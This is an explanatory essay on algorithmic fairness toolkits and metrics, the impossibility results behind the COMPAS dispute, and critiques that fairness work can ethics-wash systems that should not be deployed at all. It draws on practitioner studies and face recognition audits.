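# Ethics-washing critiques of algorithmic fairness work and the decision whether to deploy a model at all

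## What do fairness toolkits measure, and what is ethics-washing?

Algorithmic fairness research studies how automated systems treat different groups of people. It focuses mainly on models that help make decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job interview or a loan, whom a welfare office investigates for fraud, and which defendants wait for trial in jail. These models learn patterns from past records and give each new person a score or a yes-or-no label. A model can be right most of the time and still make far more mistakes about one group than another. Fairness work is the research and engineering that measures or reduces such differences, and over the past decade it has produced free software that any engineer can run.

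Critics of algorithmic fairness work object that comparing groups within a model overlooks larger questions, such as whether the decision should be automated at all, what say the people affected have, and what officials do with the scores. Some add that a good fairness result can make a harmful system look ethically approved, which they call ethics-washing. The underlying issue is the decision to deploy, meaning the choice of whether to use a system on real people at all, as distinct from how to improve it. Judging the critics' case requires knowing what the software computes and exactly what they allege.

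### What a toolkit does

A fairness toolkit is software, or sometimes a guided procedure, for fairness work. Two of the best known are AI Fairness 360, which IBM released in 2018, and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft the same year and has run under independent governance since 2021. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) lists two main functions for such software: providing ready-made metrics, and providing algorithms that change a model when the metrics look bad.

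The measuring part of a fairness toolkit needs three columns of data: what turned out to be true of each person, what the model predicted, and which group the person belongs to. The Fairlearn library splits the data by group, computes the same figure for each, such as an error rate, and reports the difference or the ratio (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, *Fairlearn*, 2023). A fairness metric is a number like this that compares a model's results across groups. Another toolkit, AI Fairness 360, came out with 71 metrics. In *AI Fairness 360*, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) defend including so many by arguing that no single metric suits every context, so users have to choose based on their knowledge of the subject and their view of the world.

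An invented example shows how the common metrics work. A company must choose whom to interview from 2,000 applicants. Group A has 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 are qualified, and group B has 1,000, of whom 200 are qualified. The company buys a screening program without knowing that it ignores the applications and picks 20% of applicants at random. On average, the program selects 200 people from each group. Of these, 80 are qualified and 120 unqualified in group A, while 40 are qualified and 160 unqualified in group B.

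An analyst could now compute, for each group:

- the selection rate, the share of all applicants whom the screen selects. When groups have equal selection rates, the screen satisfies statistical parity, also known as demographic parity.
- the true positive rate, the share of qualified applicants whom it selects. The rest of the qualified make up the false negative rate.
- the false positive rate, the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects. In hiring a false positive is a stroke of luck for the applicant. In fraud detection or policing, where the model flags people for suspicion, it is an injury. If true and false positive rates both match across groups, the screen satisfies equalized odds, or error rate balance.
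- precision, the share of selected applicants who are qualified. Equal precision across groups goes by the name of predictive parity.

The table gives these figures for the random screen and for a better program that reads the applications and finds most of the qualified people.

| | Random screen, A | Random screen, B | Informed screen, A | Informed screen, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People selected | 200 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
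| Qualified people selected | 80 | 40 | 320 | 160 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 13.3% | 5% |
| Precision | 40% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive share | 12% | 16% | 8% | 4% |

Bellamy and colleagues used four metrics in their own experiments: the difference in selection rates, the ratio of selection rates, the difference in true positive rates, and the average of the differences in true and false positive rates. The random screen gets the ideal value on all four, but it is worthless because an unqualified applicant has the same chance of being selected as a qualified one. Only precision differs between the groups, because the people selected from each group are qualified at the same rate as the people who applied from it.

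An attentive user would notice this, because both toolkits make it easy to look at accuracy next to fairness, and the random screen's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on qualified and unqualified people) is 50%, the same as a coin flip. The four fairness metrics don't reveal the problem because they compare one group with another, and a screen can fail both groups equally. They don't measure validity, which is whether the model predicts what its users think it predicts.

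People often confuse the false positive share, in the last row of the table, with the false positive rate. The share is the number of people wrongly selected divided by everyone in the group, while the rate divides that number by only the unqualified people in the group. Under the random screen, the false positive rates are equal, but the shares are 12% for A and 16% for B. If this were a fraud model, a resident of B would run a greater risk of a groundless investigation than a resident of A, and an official could still truthfully report equal false positive rates.

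Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes standard practice as picking one metric, computing it on a test set and comparing the result with a fixed threshold. A common threshold is the four-fifths rule from American employment practice, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. The informed screen fails this test with a ratio of 50%, while the lottery passes with 100%. Ferrara's criticism is that measurements for small groups are noisy. If a group has only 25 qualified members, a 20% lottery picks five of them on average, but it could easily pick three or seven, giving a measured true positive rate of 12% or 28% by chance.

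### How toolkits change a model

When a metric shows a gap, the toolkit offers ways to correct it in the training data, during training, or in the finished model's output.

Reweighing, one of the methods in AI Fairness 360, adjusts the training data by giving each combination of group and outcome its own weight. In the hiring example, 30% of all applicants are qualified, so a qualified applicant from B would count one and a half times in training and a qualified applicant from A three-quarters of a time. With matching weights for unqualified applicants, the weighted share of qualified applicants is 30% in both groups. Other methods add a constraint during training, so that the algorithm looks for the most accurate model whose false negative rates differ between groups by no more than a set amount. Fairlearn can apply such a constraint to most ordinary learning algorithms.

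Corrections to the output are the easiest to apply because they don't change the model. Fairlearn's version sets a separate cut-off score for each group. A related method in AI Fairness 360 randomly changes some of the model's decisions, with probabilities calculated to make the groups' error rates match. The informed screen, for example, has false positive rates of 13.3% in group A and 5% in group B. The correction that adds the fewest errors overall leaves group A unchanged. In group B, it replaces the screen's decision for one applicant in nine with a lottery that accepts four out of five. The screen then satisfies equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 13.3% in both groups. However, precision in group B falls from 80% to 60%, and no applicant in either group is assessed any better than before.

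Bellamy and colleagues tested their nine bias-correction algorithms on three standard datasets (census incomes, German credit records and criminal risk scores), using 25 random splits of each. In their main worked example, on the census data, reweighing improved the fairness metrics with little loss of accuracy. A method that favours the disadvantaged group in borderline cases improved the metrics more but significantly reduced accuracy. The fairness metrics also varied far more between splits than accuracy did, especially in the German data with its 1,000 records, which supports Ferrara's concern about noise.

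### What the impossibility result rules out

The fall in precision in the corrected screen was not bad engineering. Arithmetic forces it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula that links the quantities. Write p for the base rate, the share of the group that is in fact positive (here, qualified), PPV for precision, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

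FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

The qualified people whom the screen selects make up a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, the screen also selects (1 − PPV) / PPV unqualified people. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group that the screen selects wrongly, and dividing that by the unqualified share, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate. For the random screen, this is 0.667 × 1.5 × 0.2, or 20%, in group A and 0.25 × 4 × 0.2, also 20%, in group B. Because the base rates differ, precision has to differ for the error rates to be equal. In the informed screen, precision and false negative rates are the same in both groups, so the false positive rates have to differ.

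Chouldechova was responding to a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among people who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were right. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants. With those rates, equal precision and equal false negative rates, the formula gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. The real gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the black defendants who did reoffend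 than of the white defendants who did.

The gap leads to unequal punishment when a high-risk rating brings a heavier penalty. Chouldechova considers a simple policy with one penalty for low-risk defendants and a longer one for high-risk defendants. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between the groups equals the difference in false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. If the penalties differ by ten months and the false positive rates by 20 percentage points, people in one group who would not have reoffended serve an average of two months more than their counterparts in the other.

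Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had already proved a more general version for scores instead of yes-or-no labels. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people with a score of, say, 0.4, 40% turn out positive, in each group separately.
- Balance for the positive class: people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups.
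- Balance for the negative class: people who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. Even a score that almost meets all three requires almost perfect prediction or almost equal base rates.

The result proves only that an imperfect predictor cannot meet all of these conditions at once for groups with different base rates, though people often cite it for more. A predictor can still meet some of them. The random screen has equal error rates, and the informed one has equal precision. It is also still possible to narrow a gap. Chouldechova's version considers precision only among the selected, so an imperfect screen can sometimes meet all its conditions. A screen that selected half the qualified people in each group and nobody else would have 100% precision,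 a false positive rate of zero and equal false negative rates, whatever the base rates. It would fail Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions, because calibration also covers the people rejected, of whom 25% in A would be qualified, against 11% in B.

The theorem has two further limits that matter when deciding whether to deploy a model. It gives no reason to prefer a caseworker to a model, because it holds for any way of assigning scores and, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, applies to human decision-makers as much as to algorithms. Its base rates also come from the records, so if past managers failed to recognise good applicants from group B, the formula will use the 20% as if it were correct.

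### From greenwashing to ethics-washing

The word "ethics-washing" comes from "greenwashing", which *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing* (Seele and Schultz, 2022) traces to the biologist Jay Westerveld. In 1986, Westerveld criticized hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet. Reusing towels does save water, but he objected to hotels using the practice to present themselves as green when their aim was to cut laundry costs.

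The term "ethics-washing" entered technology debates in 2018. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) credits it to the legal scholar Chris Marsden, at a conference in Cambridge that May. Wagner argues that governments which cannot or will not regulate technology turn to ethics as an easier alternative, and that companies welcome it as a new name for self-regulation. The chapter's example is a panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. Wagner still sees a role for ethics, and sets six minimum conditions for taking an ethical initiative seriously, none of which a fairness metric meets on its own. They include early involvement of outsiders, independent oversight, and a clear statement of what happens when the initiative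 conflicts with the law.

According to *Digital ethicswashing*, a literature review by Schultz, Conti and Seele (2024), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the term "ethics-washing" famous. Metzinger sat on the 52-member expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. In slides from March 2019, Metzinger (2019) defined ethics-washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation, and counted 23 company representatives and four philosophers in the group. Klöver and Fanta interviewed several members for *No red lines*. Metzinger told them that he and a developer from the retailer Zalando had been assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as scoring citizens. Industry representatives then pushed to have the expression deleted, and the final text does not contain it.

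The Commission published the guidelines on 8 April 2019. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on some rejected passages, shared Metzinger's disappointment the next day in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger dismissed the talk of trustworthy AI as decoration for an investment strategy. He also called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject in the same article, so his accusation does not require that the ethical work be bad.

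### Intent and effect

Metzinger defines ethics-washing by its purpose, as holding a debate in order to put off regulation. *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (Floridi, 2019), by another member of the expert group, also defines "ethics bluewashing" by its purpose, as making misleading claims or taking superficial measures in order to appear more ethical than one is. Floridi treats the use of ethics to fend off legislation as a separate malpractice, "ethics lobbying". Proving intent requires evidence of what people wanted, such as internal documents or testimony. Klöver and Fanta's interviews provide testimony that company representatives fought the red lines. Metzinger infers that they did so to buy time, which is plausible, but they would have voted the same way if they honestly believed the red lines were unworkable.

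Other descriptions of ethics-washing don't require an intent to deceive. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, defines it as feigned ethical concern, but also quotes two of its fellows on the illusory sense that someone is dealing with the ethical issues, which can arise even when everyone means well. ACT Wiki's *Ethics washing*, a glossary entry for corporate treasurers, includes both intended and unintended deception with the phrase "effect - or intention". Proving a misleading effect requires comparing what an audience came to believe about a system with what the ethical work supports.

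Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reports a 2019 dispute in Munich that involved both charges. Facebook had given the city's technical university $7.5 million for an AI ethics centre, and Metzinger said that nobody believed the gift was sincere. The centre's head, Christoph Lütge, replied that the outcome is what counts for ethics, whatever one thinks of the company's motives. Lütge offered this as a defence, but the same standard also implies that good motives do not excuse a misleading result.

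*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) offers a more practical test. It describes ethics-washing as ethics that works as a reputational asset and not as a binding constraint, so one can ask whether the ethical work could ever have stopped anything, without knowing anyone's motives. The accusation can also be made too easily. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) describes "ethics" as a word under siege in technology policy, where companies use it to argue for deregulation. The "bashing" of the title is the opposite error of treating all ethical work as a sham.

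Wagner and Metzinger wrote about panels, principles and guidelines, and their charge of ethics-washing changes when applied to fairness metrics. A statement of principle is hard to check, but a metric can be shown to be true, as with the random screen's equal error rates. Critics of fairness work therefore usually need to show that a true number leads people to believe something it does not support, rather than that the number is false. To cover such cases, ethics-washing can be defined as using ethical work or language to make a practice look more acceptable than that work shows it to be.

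It is hard to accuse the makers of fairness toolkits of deliberately hiding their tools' limits, because they have published them. Bellamy and colleagues write that their metrics "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations". Weerts and colleagues go further, writing that nobody can guarantee that a system is fair and that fairness work may sometimes mean arguing against deploying it at all. But these warnings may not reach a manager who sees only a row of matching percentages, so the toolkits could still mislead people even if their makers don't intend it.

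Evidence can test the remaining claims. Critics say that fairness work distracts people from problem formulation (the step that turns a social aim into something a model can predict), from the people the system makes decisions about, and from what happens once officials start using the scores. These claims are comparative, so they fail if people would have ignored these issues even without fairness work. Critics also say that fairness work lends legitimacy to systems that should not be used. That claim is about what people believe and how they act on it. It would look weak if bad fairness results regularly stopped systems from being used, or if buyers and regulators who saw good results still asked whether the system worked.

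## Do fairness toolkits draw attention away from whether a problem should be automated?

One of the clearest statements of the distraction argument is a satire. In *A Mulching Proposal*, Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) pose as researchers helping a fictional multinational, Logan-Nolan Industries, improve an algorithm. The company grinds old people into food, which it presents as a solution to an ageing population and a shortage of farmland. It first paid the families of volunteers, but too few people volunteered. Its new system searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, estimates from photographs which of them are over 60, and sends drones to collect them. When focus groups react badly, the company turns to the researchers, who assess the system for fairness, accountability and transparency, the three values that a leading conference on algorithmic fairness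 is named after.

To test fairness, the researchers run the system on 900 photographs and report the share of each group that it marks for mulching. It marks 44.6% of white cisgender men, 11.2% of black cisgender women and only around 1% of some transgender and non-binary groups. The researchers call this unacceptable, and the engineers add data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, transgender people and people of colour. The rates for all 30 groups then lie between 41.2% and 56.9%. The rate for white cisgender men is still 44.6%, so the system has become fairer by marking far more people in the other groups.

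The researchers say they are checking for false positives and false negatives, but their tables contain only selection rates. To calculate a false positive rate, they would need a record of who deserved mulching, and a false positive would be someone the company killed who did not deserve it. Anyone who calculates these error rates therefore accepts that some people do deserve to be mulched.

To make the system accountable, the researchers have the drone give each person ten seconds to object and connect anyone who does to a human operator, who can reverse the decision. Relatives get 30 days to appeal, and the company will supply a replacement old person at a discount. To make the system transparent, they have the drone provide a list of the variables behind the decision, and a public website lets anyone upload a photograph and see the result, which also gives the company more data. The researchers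 never ask whether the company may kill people, whether someone with few friends is worth less, or whether the project should stop. They imagine a critic who objects that "Sometimes the problem is not how the sausage gets made", and reply that they are simply researchers.

The satire proves that a system can meet a standard of fairness and still be monstrous, but not that fairness work makes people overlook the monstrosity. Any real auditor would notice a massacre. The worry is about systems whose faults are harder to see, such as software that predicts who will commit a crime.

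### Five traps

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) explain how competent, well-meaning researchers could end up in a similar position. Computer scientists learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore what surrounds it. They argue that fairness belongs to whole institutions, such as courts, so a researcher who examines only the model leaves out most of what matters. The paper describes five ways of making this mistake, and its main example is the pretrial risk tool, which estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime if released.

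- The framing trap is to analyse too small a part of the system. A developer may guarantee that a tool's recommendations differ by race by no more than a set amount, but judges decide who goes to jail. If they follow the tool for some defendants and overrule it for others, the guarantee says nothing reliable about who ends up there.
- The portability trap is to reuse a solution outside the setting it was designed for. Programmers prize reusable code, and the same algorithm can sort loan applicants, job candidates or defendants. Its assumptions about fairness may suit only one of these, and even two courts in different places can have different concerns.
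- The formalism trap is to take a mathematical definition for the full meaning of fairness. Under American employment law, for example, failing the four-fifths rule only opens the argument. The employer can defend a test as job-related and necessary, and the other side can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative.
- The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a tool changes the institution that adopts it. Judges have several reasons for punishing people, including rehabilitation and deterrence. If a sentencing tool puts a number on dangerousness alone, they may start to give dangerousness more weight.
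- The solutionism trap is to forget that the best answer may involve no technology. A court that wants to jail fewer people before trial could release everyone charged with a non-violent offence by default, and it would then need no risk score for them.

The solutionism trap bears most directly on the decision to deploy. According to Selbst and colleagues, researchers who start with a model and gradually take in more of its social context never get a chance to ask whether anyone should build it. They therefore suggest considering the traps in reverse order. Before building a risk tool, researchers would compare it with the existing human process and with policies that would make it unnecessary. If a law already requires the tool, as Pennsylvania's does for sentencing, they would go straight to the other four traps.

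In *The Seductive Diversion of "Solving" Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), written for a general audience, Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argue that even a successful correction for bias can do harm. If a face recognition system works badly on black women, fixing it makes it more effective for watching them. Powles and Nissenbaum also complain that people who work on bias always aim to fix the system rather than use a different one, or none.

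Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, examined when, in ordinary work, someone decides what a model will predict. They spent six months with a corporate data science team that wanted to find better sales leads for car dealers and ended up trying to predict people's credit scores. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* quotes their description of this process as a "negotiated, not faithful, translation" and notes that the available tools and resources affected it. Predicting credit scores raises different ethical questions from predicting who wants a car, and a fairness check on the finished model would not examine the choice between them. But the team switched for practical convenience, and that pressure exists whether or not anyone runs a fairness check.

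### COMPAS without the disparity

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, a chapter published in 2026, tests the fairness approach with a thought experiment about COMPAS, the criminal risk score. ProPublica found that the score's false positive rates differed by race. Narayanan asks whether it would be just to use the score if the reporters had found no racial disparity.

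Narayanan doesn't settle the matter, but several objections would remain even if disparities between defendants were eliminated. Jailing people for what they might do arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents. Defendants may be unable to understand or challenge a score. Detention also burdens the neighbourhoods that lose the most people to it, and risk scores may be a stopgap that delays deeper reform. These objections concern what the state owes every defendant, or what the system does to society, rather than how one defendant fares relative to another.

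Evidence can also bear on whether to automate a decision at all. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded that even short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose that high a risk. If they are right, a risk score would not justify detaining anyone, even if its error rates were equal for black and white defendants. Hypothetical choices are an unreliable way to measure the value of liberty, and Narayanan accepts that other methods might give different answers. Still, a fairness metric could not have produced this finding, because the finding concerns the harm of detention itself.

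Narayanan, who calls co-writing a textbook on fairness in machine learning "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment", argues that disparity became the dominant concern because the fairness frame appealed to each group in the movement. Computer scientists got a clean mathematical problem. Legal scholars got new puzzles under established discrimination law, which businesses already had reason to fear. Journalists got stories of injustice that readers recognised immediately, and the academic dispute over whether unequal error rates matter hardly affected public opinion. Campaigners could draw new attention to old inequalities and present their demands as enforcement of existing law, without reopening a partisan fight over redistribution. Companies found all this less threatening than calls for systemic reform, so they adopted the language too.

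This is a former insider's interpretation, and Narayanan admits to generalising broadly. Most of the attractions on the list are also merits. A concern that the public understands and the law already recognises is a good one to campaign on. Narayanan objects that it crowds out concerns without these advantages, such as whether a tool works.

Narayanan's main example is hiring software. Some products score applicants on a recorded video interview, or on a game that measures how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Journalists in Bavaria tested one video product, Retorio, and found that it gave the same recording a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Vendors use bias audits as a selling point, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors test its product's validity. He suspects that employers don't mind, because the software saves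 money and their own interviews are poor predictors anyway. On his account, work on the software's fairness is "a bandage for a bandage", because the software itself only covers up a broken hiring process.

Narayanan believes that such software would be harmful even if it treated all groups equally, because making applicants perform for a machine demeans them. Employers use it mainly to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the engineers who build it, so lower-income people bear most of the harm. The usual fairness definitions would not capture this disparity, because they compare only people assessed by the same system, and better-paid applicants rarely are.

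### What toolkits contain and how people use them

If the critics are right, the narrowing should be visible in the toolkits and in how people use them. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) read the documentation of 27 AI ethics toolkits, chosen for variety from 57 they found in May and June 2021. Technology companies had produced 16 of the 27. The sample includes Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, as well as checklists, cards and workshop guides.

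Some toolkits describe fairness as a social problem as well as a technical one, and many urge their users to involve outsiders, including the people a system will affect. Few explain how to find these people or how to handle the imbalance of power between them and a company. Most of the practical help is for developers and data scientists working on models. One toolkit's documentation says its report will rate a model as fair if the results are fair on every metric.

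Some toolkits were exceptions. A set of cards from the design firm IDEO recommends letting any team member call a pause when a feature doesn't feel "human-centered". The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit gives community groups questions to ask officials and vendors. But only one toolkit in the sample had material on workplace organising, which employees might need if their managers ignored the pause.

Wong and colleagues worry that practitioners may come to think that problems a toolkit doesn't cover aren't really ethical problems. Their study cannot confirm this because it examines what toolkits contain, not how people use them. They also say that their criticism is not a call to abandon toolkits.

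*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* observed 11 industry practitioners who had met fairness problems in their jobs but had never used a toolkit. Each first built a model to help teachers decide which pupils should get extra tutoring, using data on about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools. In an hour-long interview, they then explored Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 and tried to apply one of them while thinking aloud.

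Seven participants had set the task up as regression, which means predicting a number, such as a grade. Five of them switched to classification, which sorts pupils into categories, once they realised that the toolkits supported it better. Only two of the 11 expressed concern about letting the software shape the problem. The switch can matter a good deal because teachers who see predicted grades can choose the cut-off for tutoring themselves, whereas a yes-or-no label relies on a cut-off already chosen by whoever built the model.

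This is direct evidence, though on a small scale, that a fairness toolkit can influence problem formulation. The study couldn't show whether toolkits stop people from questioning automation, because participants were told to build a model, which the researchers acknowledge left little room to ask whether machine learning was appropriate at all. The participants didn't think a toolkit could settle everything. Several wanted to consult specialists about the data, and one would have talked to education and legal experts before doing any modelling. But when writing code, most copied examples from the tutorials, and only one tried to reason through the implications of choosing a particular metric or sensitive feature.

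Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, came closest to testing the distraction claim. They interviewed 30 practitioners, 20 of whom had used Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. The other ten worked on a plan to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, took a tutorial on one of the toolkits, and then worked on a second plan, to predict how much medical care people would use. The brief was to investigate whether machine learning could help, so participants could in principle have answered that it couldn't. The researchers recorded which harms participants brought up, including harms unrelated to a model's outputs, such as an undesirable purpose.

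Before the tutorial, the ten newcomers did not naturally think about fairness between groups. Afterwards, they discussed unequal results and trade-offs between metrics. On wider harms, Balayn and colleagues found no evidence that the toolkits had a good or bad influence.

Some participants treated fairness as a box to tick. Six of the ten who were new to fairness work took the toolkits at face value, as did four of the nine with some experience and two of the eleven with the most. They ran every available metric without considering what it meant, or approved a model once the numbers reached a value they had often picked arbitrarily. Experience may teach people to be more critical, or critical people may be more likely to stay in the field. With groups this small, chance could also explain part of the difference.

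The finding on wider harms is weak evidence against the strongest form of the distraction claim, that a toolkit quickly narrows its user's view. With ten newcomers, only a large effect would have stood out. The interviews also lasted about two hours and included many questions about harm, which could easily have offset any narrowing the toolkit caused. One participant credited the discussion more than the toolkit with a change of perspective.

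### Does leaving a question out stop people from asking it?

The studies provide good evidence that toolkits mostly leave out the question of whether to automate. But toolkits can distract people from that question only if they would otherwise have asked it, which seems doubtful in many companies. Participants in the study by Balayn and colleagues often remarked that the people who request a model have the final say on deploying it, and two explained that the decision to develop a system depends mainly on how useful it is to the business, for example in saving time and money. If developers stopped using toolkits, the same people would still make these decisions for the same reasons.

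It is also unclear whether a deeper ethical review would have replaced the toolkit. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* surveyed practitioners about their workplaces, and only five of the 31 who answered the relevant question said that their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness. Fifteen said that it had none, and 11 weren't sure. Without a toolkit, many of them might not have addressed fairness at all.

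Researchers could test this more directly by giving teams a set of proposed systems, some plainly unsuitable for automation, and providing only half the teams with a toolkit. They could then count how many teams in each half recommend against building. Neither practitioner study did this.

Critics can reply that their claim is about a whole field and the public debate around it, not about what one developer considers. Researchers, reporters and legislators have limited time, so the time they spend on disparities leaves less for other things. This version of the claim is more plausible, but nobody can observe how the past decade would have gone without ProPublica's investigation. Many scholars assert or imply that incremental improvements can hold back deeper reform, but Narayanan concedes that this is hard to test and that it is unclear whether the push for fairness makes injustices worse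 or is merely ineffective against them.

The field's history gives some reason to doubt that fairness work draws attention away from whether to automate. Selbst and colleagues published their five traps at the fairness community's conference in 2019, and Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to develop one of the technical methods it criticises. Narayanan, too, came to his critique after years of fairness research. He also mentions a "second wave" of work on algorithmic accountability, which asked which systems anyone should build. So fairness work may have delayed people from raising the larger question, but it didn't prevent them, and some of those who raised it had learned the limits of the metrics by working on them.

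Others argue that findings of disparity open the larger debate. Narayanan gives this view some credit, quoting a 2020 paper by Rediet Abebe and colleagues on how computing can draw new attention to long-standing social problems. One reason is that bias is much easier to measure in a central system than in the decisions of many officials. A judge's habits may stay hidden for a whole career, while anyone with the records can compare a score's errors across groups.

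The debate over pretrial detention fits this view reasonably well. Scholars were arguing against punishing people on the basis of predictions in 2007, but COMPAS became famous because of the racial disparity ProPublica reported nine years later. By 2018, civil rights groups had issued a joint statement of concerns about pretrial risk tools. Selbst and colleagues cite it for the option of releasing people charged with non-violent offences by default, which goes well beyond equalising error rates. The order of events doesn't prove that concern about the disparity led to this proposal, because criminal justice has its own reform movements, which might have reached the same position without fairness metrics.

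Even when a disparity starts the debate, a system's owner may be able to end it easily by removing the disparity. If critics object only that the system flags one group too often, the owner can flag the other groups more, as Logan-Nolan did. Adjusting the rates does not address the objection that the scores predict nothing, or that the state has no right to jail people on a forecast.

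## Who decides what counts as fair, and can affected people refuse the system?

A fairness toolkit leaves the choice of metric to its user, who usually works for the organisation that owns the system. That choice is moral as well as technical. Weinberg's survey of 58 critical works, *Rethinking Fairness* (2022), reports Green and Hu's argument that every fairness measure contains judgements about what the system is for and what people are entitled to. The people the system assesses rarely make those judgements, and Weinberg lists these people's absence as one of nine recurring complaints about fairness work.

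Representing affected people can mean including them in the data, asking for their opinions, or giving them power over whether the system goes ahead. An organisation that has only improved its data can truthfully call its system more representative, even if no outsiders had a say in it.

### Being in the data

The best-known argument for including people in the data comes from research on software that predicts a person's gender from a photo of their face. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products in April and May 2017 on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and compared error rates by gender and skin type.

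| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A company could have advertised its product as about 90% accurate without mentioning that it misclassified a third of darker-skinned women. The gap also appeared among the South African members of parliament alone, whose portraits were of consistent quality, so poorer photographs from some parliaments cannot fully explain it.

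Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the companies' training data contained too few faces like those the software got wrong. Lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one existing collection of test photographs and 86% of another. Buolamwini and Gebru called for more inclusive collections, and for companies to report gaps between groups and close them. They said accountability should also include consent and redress, which their paper did not cover. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a 2019 follow-up audit by Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies had updated their products and substantially reduced the gaps.

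Powles and Nissenbaum object that such fixes make the software better at watching people, an objection that predates *Gender Shades*. *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (Hassein, 2017) responded to a talk in which Buolamwini described wearing a white mask so that face-detecting software would register a face. Hassein, a programmer and political organiser, sympathised but asked who would benefit once machines could reliably identify Black people. Police in Baltimore had used face recognition to identify people who took part in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death, and correct matches harmed those people. Hassein therefore saw "some temporary advantages" in remaining hard to recognise.

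Zoé Samudzi made the same argument in The Daily Beast's *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way*. When Google began collecting data from people with dark skin to improve its face recognition, the campaigner Malkia Cyril also made this argument in a comment that MediaJustice republished.

Whether errors protect anyone depends on the kind of error. Face recognition, unlike the software in *Gender Shades*, compares photographs to decide whether they show the same person. A missed match may hide someone from the police, as Hassein hoped, but a false match may send the police after a stranger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17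 months in jail for an assault someone else committed, after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests hundreds of facial recognition systems, finds fairly small differences between groups in missed matches and much larger ones in false matches. The errors of current systems therefore do little to protect Black people from being identified, and considerably increase their risk of being wrongly identified. This undermines the idea that inaccuracy is useful, but not Hassein's other suggestion, to ban police from using the software. A ban would prevent harm from both correct and false matches.

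Face recognition has become far more accurate since 2018, but error rates still differ between demographic groups. The Federation of American Scientists reports that among the ten best systems in NIST's tests, false matches are on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that the racial gap is closer to 1.5 times in practice. A vendor has an interest in a low figure, but NIST's figure is also imperfect because it uses country of birth as a stand-in for race.

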